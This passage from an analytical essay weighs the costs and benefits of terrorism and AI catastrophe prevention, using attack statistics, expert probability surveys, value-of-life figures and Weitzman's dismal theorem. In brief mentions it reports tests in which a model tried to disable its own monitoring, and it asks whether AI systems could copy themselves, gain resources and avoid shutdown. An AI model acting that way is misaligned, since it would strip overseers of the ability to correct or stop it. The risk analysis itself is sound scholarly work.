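Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether 9/11 was an outlier. They started with 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 through 2007 and removed the 9/11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500. They then calculated how likely a world with this pattern of smaller attacks was to produce one as deadly as the New York attack.

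The calculation depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. Above about ten deaths, the data fit a curve called a power law, on which attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Extending the curve to 2,749 deaths gives each deadly attack a chance of about 27 in a million of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

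The result is sensitive to the few largest attacks, so Clauset and Woodard refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data, a technique called bootstrapping. They also tried two other curves, which fall off faster at the far end but fit the data about as well. Their estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent, and the highest had a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 67 percent. Data ending in 1998 led to a similar conclusion, so an analyst could have made roughly the same estimate before 9/11.

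By this estimate, 9/11 was neither a freak event nor something to expect every few years. Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack that deadly somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021 if terrorists kept attacking as often as they did in 2007. None occurred, which is unsurprising at any probability in that range.

Even the top of the range, about 6 percent a year, does little to justify the $75 billion. If each such attack cost $200 billion, Mueller and Stewart's figure for 9/11, the expected loss would be about $12 billion a year worldwide, and removing 45 percent of it would be worth less than $6 billion. Neither pair of researchers did this calculation, but it suggests that the fat-tail objection can justify the spending only through attacks much larger than 9/11. No data show whether the curve still holds for attacks that kill a million people.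 Clauset and Woodard also assumed that whatever produces terrorist attacks stays roughly the same, but they doubted this would be true in the long run, partly because technology changes.

Mueller and Stewart reply that analysts cope with many hazards that vary widely from year to year. Tornado deaths, for example, can differ twentyfold between one year and the next. This reply is weak because ten years of tornado deaths still give a usable average, whereas a single year accounts for 86 percent of the terrorism deaths in a 47-year record.

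In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) argue that most of a black swan's impact comes from the reaction to it. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized the term for a rare, unexpected event with extreme consequences, and he thinks such events drive most of history. Mueller and Stewart object that he picked events by their consequences and so left out shocks that changed little. In 1985, for example, a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Relative to its population, Canada lost almost as many people as the United States did on 9/11. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and the attack had few lasting effects, whereas the United States responded to 9/11 by going to war.

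Mueller and Stewart also think people mistake unusual events for signs of what is coming. After 9/11, American intelligence agencies were certain that a second, worse wave of attacks was coming, and it never came. When Mueller and Stewart wrote, almost no other terrorist attack had done even a tenth as much damage as 9/11. The gap narrowed on October 7, 2023, when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Clauset and Woodard's curve allows for attacks of that size, with death tolls between those of the attacks in Sinjar and New York.

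The argument about reactions is a good reason for governments to stay calm after an attack, but it doesn't make the attack less likely. It is also little help with human extinction, because no one would survive to overreact and all the harm would come from the event itself.

### Nuclear forecasts that failed

Mueller and Stewart had a stronger case against predictions of nuclear terrorism, because the forecasters had given numbers and dates. They cite Graham Allison's 2004 forecast that an attack within ten years was more likely than not. They also cite the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or other means, at 20 percent a year. They calculate that Garwin's rate implied a 91 percent chance of at least one explosion by 2018.

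In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison described experts and officials as "virtually unanimous" that nuclear terrorism was a real and present danger, and named John Mueller as the most vocal skeptic. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the thought of a terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction kept every senior leader awake at night.

The years without an explosion are strong evidence against Garwin's forecast of 20 percent a year. Suppose that in 2007 someone found that rate and 1 percent a year equally believable. The chance of eleven years without an explosion is about 9 percent at the higher rate and about 90 percent at the lower one, so by 2018 this person should have thought the lower rate roughly ten times as likely as Garwin's. Allison's forecast was less confident, so the evidence against it is weaker. But eleven years without an explosion barely help distinguish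 1 percent a year from one in 10,000, because both rates make that outcome very likely.

Allison had also made the forecast conditional, calling the attack likely "on the current path." In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) asked whether the world had been lucky or had reduced the risk. If governments secured enough nuclear material after 2004, the forecast might have been right about what would have happened otherwise. A conditional forecast like this is very hard to prove wrong. Allison renewed the warning for the decade that began in 2015, and that decade also passed without a nuclear attack.

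The best evidence against these forecasts concerns the steps terrorists would have to complete. They would need to find corrupt foreign collaborators they could trust, obtain heavily guarded material, staff a machine shop with top scientists and technicians, and move a heavy, untested bomb into position without attracting attention. The journalist William Langewiesche studied this process and reported in 2007 that, on the best information, no one had "gotten anywhere near this." Failure at the early steps is more informative than the absence of an explosion, because there would be no explosion whether a group had come close or never started.

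### What AI researchers and forecasters estimate

Nearly all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are opinions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," and the version of the question varied between respondents.

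In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues compared specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, usually about a year ahead. The 169 participants in their 2022 tournament spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. In these forecasts, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

The two groups remained far apart, so some of the same researchers tried again. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. They came to understand each other better but hardly changed their estimates.

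| Who answered | Harm they were asked about | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
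| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Individual estimates varied widely. In the survey of researchers, the averages for the three questions were between 14 and 19 percent, above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Only about 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

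The answers also depended on how the questions were worded. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could ruin humanity's future, so the second question in the table should have produced a lower number than the first, but its median was twice as high. The researchers' forecasts of AI progress were similarly inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116.

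People also find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a study that Kunreuther describes, people could not tell how safe a chemical plant was when its yearly chance of a catastrophic accident varied from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Karger and colleagues found the same difficulty when they surveyed the public about the risk of extinction. The typical answer was a few percent when people answered in percentages, but below one in a million when the researchers asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events.

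Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is a large risk by Mueller and Stewart's standards. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, it gives each person about a one in 20,000 chance per year of dying in an extinction caused by AI. That is about two hundred times an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack since 1970. Unlike the terrorism figure, which comes from counting deaths, the AI figure is a judgment about something that has never happened.

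The tournament's short-range forecasts offer some evidence about whose judgment to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked them in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and AI specialists an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July. Both groups had underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more, which weakens the case for preferring their judgment on AI. The result doesn't vindicate the specialists' fears, though, because participants who did better on the short-range questions did not hold noticeably different views about extinction.

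Well-known individuals have given higher estimates. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly," which could include many outcomes other than extinction. A proportionality test should use such estimates only if it is clear which harm each one describes.

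Some experts have never examined the main arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and 78 percent of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

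### Skeptics who reject the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have only personal judgment, because they have no record of similar events and no accepted theory. Their skill at predicting such rare events also can't be tested.

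Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Many of the extinction scenarios depend on this idea. If it is confused, it makes little sense to ask how likely such a machine is to kill everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median is not comparable to a crash rate. But an official who ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is treating the probability as zero, which has no better support than the other numbers. Break-even analysis is a more sensible way to use the estimates. A measure that breaks even at a probability of 0.01 percent passes on every estimate in the table. If a measure needs a probability of 5 percent to break even, the decision depends on which estimate the official believes, and the official should say so.

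### Smaller AI harms and the insurers who cover them

Smaller AI harms do have a record, though a poor one. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, reports that the database had 233 incidents for 2024, 56 percent more than for the year before. The harms vary widely. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2024 criminals used a video call with faked colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million.

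A rising count of AI incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. To tell these apart, analysts would need to know how much people use AI and how much damage each incident does. With that information, they could test a rule against fraud or a safety standard for self-driving cars much as Mueller and Stewart tested airport security.

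Better records of small harms wouldn't give a probability of extinction. Clauset and Woodard could extend their curve to larger attacks because a large bombing resembles a small one with more victims, but a system escaping human control is a different kind of event from a faked video call. The records would help more if they included near misses, such as tests in which a model tried to disable its own monitoring, because those are possible early steps toward the larger harm.

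Insurers are responding to AI somewhat as they responded to terrorism after 2001. Many ordinary policies cover losses involving AI without mentioning it, just as they once covered terrorism. Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly. Munich Re, for example, has insured companies since 2018 against AI systems that perform worse than promised. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several other large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy language, offered insurers wording to exclude generative AI from general liability coverage starting in January 2026.

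Insurers may exclude a risk even if they don't think a disaster is likely. They depend on customers' losses being mostly independent, and one faulty model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. They may also not yet have the data to price the risk. Even a thriving insurance market wouldn't help estimate the probability of extinction, because no one would be left to make or pay a claim. Premiums may eventually provide some information about AI fraud or accidents, but they can't settle the dispute in the table.

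### Who has to explain a break with the past

Mueller and Stewart put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts "savage discontinuities" in the record of terrorist attacks. They also consider it inconsistent to dismiss past attacks as a guide to how bad terrorism will get while using them to argue that New York is in more danger than Xenia, Ohio.

The rule works well when the source of the harm isn't changing much. Mueller and Stewart saw remarkably little innovation in terrorists' weapons or methods after 9/11, apart from the use of vehicles to run people down. Terrorists kept using bullets and bombs, and many of the bombs failed to go off. Because so little had changed, a forecast of far greater destruction needed a special explanation.

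METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of the software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Someone who predicts that AI will stay as harmless as it was in 2020 therefore assumes that much more capable systems will do no more damage than weak ones. That may be true, because developers may improve their safeguards just as fast, but when a hazard is changing this quickly, a forecast of continued safety needs as much defense as an alarming one.

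Growing capability isn't a sufficient explanation, however. Anderson (2008), in *The Assumptions Behind the Assumptions in the War on Terror*, argued against John Mueller that technology would make it easier for terrorists to use chemical and biological weapons. Technology has advanced since then, but no terrorist group has killed thousands of people with either type of weapon. The simplest explanation is Mueller and Stewart's, that few people outside war zones want to commit mass murder and most of those who do are incompetent.

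That explanation is also relevant to the fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. It is less reassuring than it used to be, because AI could give an incompetent person the missing skill, though not the motive. It isn't reassuring at all about systems that escape human control, since no person would need to want the harm. A forecaster who predicts that kind of disaster has to show that capable systems would pursue harmful aims and that safeguards would fail to stop them, and METR's trend isn't evidence for either claim.

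The failed nuclear forecasts count somewhat against the AI ones. They show that eminent specialists can agree about a catastrophe, give it a high probability and be wrong, and that people can maintain a warning about the "current path" however many years pass without a catastrophe. Someone who would have accepted Garwin's 20 percent estimate in 2007 because of his expertise should be more careful about accepting Hinton's. But a mistake about whether terrorists could build a bomb isn't direct evidence about AI. Terrorists had to work in secret and made no visible progress, while AI companies announce their progress, and forecasters have recently underestimated how fast it would be.

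AI forecasts that run to 2100 can't fail nearly as soon as Garwin's did, so it matters what evidence would change people's minds earlier. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both of their groups about this. One of the most informative developments they identified was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would be like discovering a terrorist group with a working machine shop and a supply of uranium, and would be a reason to raise the estimates in the table. If much more capable systems repeatedly failed to do these things, that would be a reason to lower the estimates.

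## Valuing a loss that could include everyone

Expected loss also depends on the size of the harm. Analysts can estimate that size for terrorism by adding up losses from past attacks, but for an AI catastrophe it depends almost entirely on the value they put on a life and whose lives they count.

### What made up the $200 billion

Mueller and Stewart took their $200 billion figure for 9/11 from a review of several studies, which divided most of the loss into three parts.

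| Part of the loss | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths | $20 billion |
| Property | $30 billion |
| Lost economic output | $70 billion to $140 billion |

These total $120 billion to $190 billion. The full figure also includes psychological trauma but excludes the wars that followed. Mueller and Stewart considered it somewhat high.

Deaths made up only a tenth of the $200 billion. Much of the rest came from people who stopped flying and businesses that closed. At Fort Hood, by contrast, deaths and injuries accounted for almost all of the loss, and the attack barely affected the wider economy.

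This difference is why Mueller and Stewart kept the ordinary value of a life and rejected the doubling that Lisa Robinson and colleagues had recommended to the Department of Homeland Security. Doubling adds the same premium to every death, regardless of how much fear the attack caused. Fort Hood killed more people than the Boston Marathon bombing but caused much less fear and disruption. Adding the cost of fear case by case also avoids counting losses such as canceled trips twice. For 9/11 the choice hardly matters, because doubling the value of the deaths adds only $20 billion.

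The value assigned to a life matters much more when most of the loss is deaths. One estimate put the total cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, based on a projection of 625,000 deaths. At $7 million each, those deaths come to about $4.4 trillion, or a little over a quarter of the total. In an extinction, deaths would be the whole loss, so doubling the value of a life would double the estimated loss.

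### From one life to 340 million

The simplest way to value the loss of everyone in the United States is to multiply 340 million people by $10 million each, which gives $3,400 trillion. The country produces about $29 trillion a year, or $85,000 per person, so the loss is nearly 120 times annual output.

Even a small probability of such a loss gives a large expected loss. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 implies an expected loss of about $13 trillion for the United States alone. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is roughly $165 billion a year, more than twice the $75 billion that Mueller and Stewart tested. A measure is worth only the part of the loss it removes, so this estimate alone doesn't justify spending that much.

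The value of $10 million per life is also doubtful for a risk this large. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists often derive the value from changes of about one in 10,000 in a person's annual risk of death. At $10 million per life, removing a risk of that size is worth $1,000 to each person. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that standard models give a constant value of life only for risks below roughly one in 1,000.

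The same rate implies that each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that this is less strange than it looks, because income is a yearly amount, while the payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the payment comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of annual income.

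But scaling this rate up from small risks overstates what people could pay to remove a very large one. For a one-in-two risk of death, it implies a payment of $5 million, which is more than 40 years of output per person ($3.4 million).

The error is in the opposite direction if we ask how much money people would want to accept the risk. Many would refuse any sum to take a one-in-two chance of death. In theory the two questions have nearly the same answer when the risk is tiny, so regulators can usually ignore the difference. For a large AI risk, they would have to choose one question. If companies impose the risk on people who never agreed to it, the compensation those people would demand seems the fairer measure, and it gives a higher value.

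A risk that everyone shares also differs from a risk to one person. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects family and friends to live on if the job proves fatal. People might pay more to prevent a disaster that would kill their children as well. But if the whole country pays at once, everyone becomes poorer and each further dollar is harder to give up. Economists can't tell from wages in dangerous jobs which effect is larger.

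Shulman and Thornley avoid much of this difficulty by valuing a small reduction in the risk instead of the entire loss. They consider a set of measures that would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by a tenth of a percentage point. By their definition, such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, so an American's own chance of dying would fall by about one in 1,800. That reduction is similar in size to the risks economists study. Across 330 million Americans, it amounts to 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

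Shulman and Thornley then discount this sum, which means giving a benefit less value the longer people have to wait for it. At 7 percent a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion. An analyst who values a modest AI safety measure this way doesn't need to decide whether $3.4 quadrillion is a sensible number, but an analyst valuing a measure that would remove a large risk all at once still does.

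### Posner's particle accelerator

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, tried to value the loss of everyone on Earth. One of his cases was a particle accelerator that began running at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert whatever it touched into more of the same. In the worst case, a chain reaction would shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 meters across. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely.

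Posner assumed that the accelerator would produce benefits of $250 million a year for ten years, worth $2.1 billion after discounting, and would cost $1.7 billion. He put the chance of disaster at one in 10 million a year, or one in a million over the decade. For the loss, he multiplied 6 billion people by $50,000 each and doubled the result to allow for future lives. That gave $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting. The calculation was then:

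Net benefit = $2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1 in 1,000,000 × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On these figures, the accelerator was not worth running. But Posner admitted that he had plucked the $250 million "out of the air", and the $50,000 was no better supported. He had taken a value of life in the millions and cut it a hundredfold because people tend to ignore risks below one in a million. Parson found none of his arguments for this reduction persuasive. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but that doesn't show that they value their lives less. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, objects that a death is no less of a loss because its cause was unlikely.

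Johnson then made up different inputs that seemed equally reasonable, with benefits of $350 million a year and $35,000 per life, and found that the accelerator was a great success. Parson showed that the answer also changes with the choice of safety study. The table includes their calculations and applies the same arithmetic to two other inputs Parson discusses.

| Inputs | Expected loss over ten years | Net benefit |
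|---|---|---|
| Posner's own | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Chance of disaster of 1 in 500 million a year, from a study at the European laboratory CERN | $10 million | $390 million |
| Chance of disaster of 1 in 500,000 a year, from Brookhaven's revised study | $10 billion | −$9.6 billion |
| Ordinary value of life of $5 million | $50 billion | −$49.6 billion |
| Johnson's benefits and value of life | $180 million | $1.1 billion |

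Johnson seems to have forgotten to include Posner's doubling of the loss to account for future lives. Including it lowers the gain to about $950 million but doesn't change the conclusion.

The two safety studies gave upper limits on the probability, not best guesses. The scientists reasoned that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, so such collisions couldn't be very dangerous. This reasoning supports a limit but doesn't show how far below it the true probability is. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) argues that such limits are less reassuring than they sound when converted into expected deaths. One team had put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths.

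Posner's calculation for asteroids depends much less on its exact assumptions than the one for the accelerator, whose costs and benefits were so close that any change could reverse the answer. He divided what governments spent on the asteroid danger, about $4 million a year, by the $3 quadrillion loss if an asteroid two kilometers wide killed 1.5 billion people, valued at $2 million each. This break-even analysis gave a yearly chance of about one in 800 million. Astronomers' estimates put the real chance at about one in 250,000, some 3,000 times higher. Even if the value of a life were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the danger would still deserve more attention.

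Both cases partly resemble arguments about AI. The size of the loss is as uncertain for AI as it was for the accelerator, and AI disasters can't be tracked in advance as asteroids can. But a cheap AI safety measure might pass or fail by such a wide margin that the exact value of a life doesn't matter. For an expensive one, readers should be suspicious of a single convincing total until they have seen how it changes with each input.

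### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Johnson also tried treating the end of the world as an infinite loss. Physicists had said that a newer accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Johnson reasoned that the expected loss is zero if this means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion.

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, showed that an expected loss can be infinite even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) is about global warming, but its reasoning applies to any danger with no known limit. His "dismal theorem" can be explained in four steps.

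1. Losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are. In a formula that economists often use, the harm grows without limit as consumption, meaning what people have to live on, falls toward zero.
2. Nobody has observed the worst outcomes, so analysts have to infer their probability from milder ones.
3. Analysts are therefore unsure how widely outcomes vary, as well as which outcome will happen. This extra uncertainty makes the distribution fat-tailed, so extreme outcomes are more likely than an ordinary bell curve would suggest.
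4. Expected loss is the sum of every possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, each worse set of outcomes adds more to the sum than the last, and the sum never stops growing.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, reduced the theorem to two numbers in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The first, *k*, measures how quickly worse outcomes become rarer, and the second, *α*, measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected loss is finite only if *k* + 2 − *α* is greater than zero. The table uses his two examples to show what happens each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level.

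| Example | Probability | Harm | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.5, *α* = 2.5 | About 316 times smaller | About 32 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| *k* = 1, *α* = 3.5 | 100 times smaller | About 316 times larger | About 3 times larger |

The contributions soon become negligible in the first example, but in the second they add up without limit. Both examples have fat tails, so a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite.

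Terrorism is like the first example if every death counts equally. On Clauset and Woodard's curve, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 1/25 as frequent, so each tenfold step adds only 40 percent as many expected deaths as the one before. The average is therefore finite, though the fat tail makes it hard to estimate from a short record.

Weitzman combined 22 climate studies and added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain". The Earth has not been that hot for hundreds of millions of years, so nobody has data on what such warming would do to an economy.

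Weitzman made the expected loss finite by setting a limit on how bad the end of civilization could be, much as agencies set a value on a statistical life, rather than concluding that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

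### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but thought the theorem's conditions too special to apply to most dangers. His 2010 paper illustrates what those conditions imply. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's formula, people should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat total ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad.

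Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). The infinite result disappears once there is a limit on how much losing another dollar can hurt. Pindyck added that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may make moderately bad outcomes more likely.

Nordhaus also looked for evidence of the tail Weitzman described. He argued that evidence from the Earth's ancient climate sets an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and that the distribution of past collapses in consumption doesn't have a fat enough tail. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem on estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Results from two of the three climate models did not support it, and results from the third did only at low discount rates. When they pooled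 published estimates, they could not rule it out.

Weitzman put the burden of proof on anyone who ignored the tail, whereas Mueller and Stewart had put it on anyone who predicted a break with the past. Nordhaus suggested a practical check that favors neither side. Engineers who write building codes can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. They can stop once the safe distance from the fault stops changing, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends on the rarest events.

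If each life has a finite value, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a finite loss, so the infinite result for AI can't come from them. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion. Lesser catastrophes also matter. The superforecasters gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Subtracting the extinction cases leaves at least 14 million expected deaths from disasters that humanity would survive, though this is rough because the forecasts are medians.

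### Several catastrophes at once

Valuing an AI catastrophe by itself also leaves out other possible disasters. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that even if preventing each of several catastrophes is worth its cost, preventing all of them may not be. The American Economic Association, which published the article, explains that each possible catastrophe adds to the risk people already bear and so affects what they would pay to prevent the others.

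Part of the reason is that money runs out. Suppose people would give up 30 percent of their income to remove any one of four dangers, and removing each costs 25 percent. Each measure passes a proportionality test by itself, but buying all four would leave people with nothing to live on. The value of removing one danger also depends on the others. Preventing an AI disaster is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill the same people soon afterward, and worth more once the danger of a pandemic has been removed.

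These effects are negligible for a research grant, which hardly changes anyone's income, but important for a long pause in AI training or for spending several percent of national output. In those cases a government should compare the measure both with doing nothing and with what it could do about pandemics and nuclear war.

### People not yet born

The ceiling on the loss disappears if the count includes everyone who might live in the future. Johnson shows how quickly the sum grows. At $5 million each, the 6 billion people alive when he wrote were worth $30 quadrillion. He then supposed that 6 billion people would go on living until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in about 5 billion years, and valued each year of life at $129,000:

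$129,000 × 6 billion people × 5 billion years = $3.87 septillion

That is 3.87 trillion trillion dollars, or about 130 million times the value of everyone alive today. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing that much would be an expected loss of nearly $4 trillion. Almost any measure would pass a test that used this figure, however little it reduced the risk.

Discounting changes the result just as drastically. At 3 percent a year, one of the rates that American regulators use, a benefit 100 years away counts for only 5 percent of its value. The same 5 billion years of human life are then worth about $26 quadrillion, slightly less than Johnson's figure for the living alone. No experiment can settle which rate is right. Some economists think it is wrong to value people less merely because they are born later, and the *Stern Review*, a report on climate change for the British government, used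 a rate close to zero for that part of the discount.

Analysts can also count only a limited number of future people. Posner did this by doubling the loss. Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present population, to his model of AI safety spending. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of national output.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes, but they leave future generations out of their main argument. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Treating it as one would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and no democratic government could keep such a policy for long. Shulman and Thornley can make their case without future generations because about 80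 percent of the years of life that Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive. Leaving out everyone else lowers their estimate only from $646 billion to $517 billion.

Counting only people alive today is similar to Mueller and Stewart's practice of choosing assumptions that favored the side they argued against. If an AI safety measure passes this test, it would pass more easily with future generations included. A measure that fails is harder to judge, because someone who cares about the distant future can reasonably say the test ignored the main benefit.

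Refuges are the clearest example. A shelter that keeps a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe might allow humanity to recover, but it would save hardly any of today's population, so it does badly in a test that counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should pay for such things to the extent that citizens are willing to, out of concern for people they will never meet. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion. This approach counts future people only as much as present people care about them, which some philosophers will find far too little, but a government can find out how much citizens are willing to pay by asking them.

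## How much a safety measure reduces the risk

Risk reduction is the hardest term in Mueller and Stewart's formula to observe. Investigators can count attacks and add up the damage, but to find the fraction of the expected loss that a measure removes, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Medical researchers make this comparison by giving a drug to a random half of their patients. A government can't easily protect a random half of its cities, and because there is only one world, a measure against extinction has no comparison group.

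### Why Mueller and Stewart credited the spending with half

Mueller and Stewart had no measurement of what the extra $75 billion a year achieved, so in 2011 they assumed that it reduced the risk by 45 percent, and in 2014 they assumed 50 percent. In the 2014 version, only 55 percent of the risk remained for the new spending to reduce, so they in effect assumed that it eliminated 91 percent of the remaining risk.

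They think this is generous, because people usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. A highway department, for example, puts up warning signs at a dangerous curve before it rebuilds the road. They also cite a RAND Corporation study of shopping centers, in which encouraging people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent. Searching bags at the entrances, which costs more and annoys customers, cut it by only 15 percent. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) add that most would-be terrorists show little intelligence or initiative, so inexpensive measures are enough to stop them, and expensive ones help only against a capable minority.

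The shopping-center figures are theoretical estimates. According to ASIS International's *Deterring Terrorists, Not Shoppers* (2007), RAND modeled how well 39 possible measures might work against 17 kinds of attack at three unnamed malls. The returns diminished steeply. FMLink's *RAND Corp. report describes 39 ways malls can combat terrorism* (2007) reports that the best six to ten measures could cut the risk to one-fifteenth of what it would otherwise be, so all the others together could remove less than 7 percent of the original risk.

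But ASIS International also describes a study for the National Institute of Justice in which about two-thirds of security directors considered their antiterrorism training inadequate. None of the eight American malls the researchers visited had a plan for coordinating with first responders. If guards don't know what to do about a suspicious package, asking people to report one will remove much less than 60 percent of the risk.

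Mueller and Stewart's conclusion doesn't depend much on the size of the risk reduction, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Even if the new spending had worked perfectly, it would have broken even only if 150 Boston-size attacks a year would have happened without it. At a risk reduction of 50 percent, the break-even number is 300 attacks a year, and at 10 percent it is 1,500.

Uncertainty about risk reduction matters much more for AI than for counterterrorism. A research grant might remove a thousandth of the risk, a millionth, or none of it. The superforecasters' estimate implies an expected loss of about $165 billion a year for the United States, so removing a thousandth of the risk would be worth $165 million a year, and removing a millionth would be worth $165,000.

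### Whether security kept the death toll low

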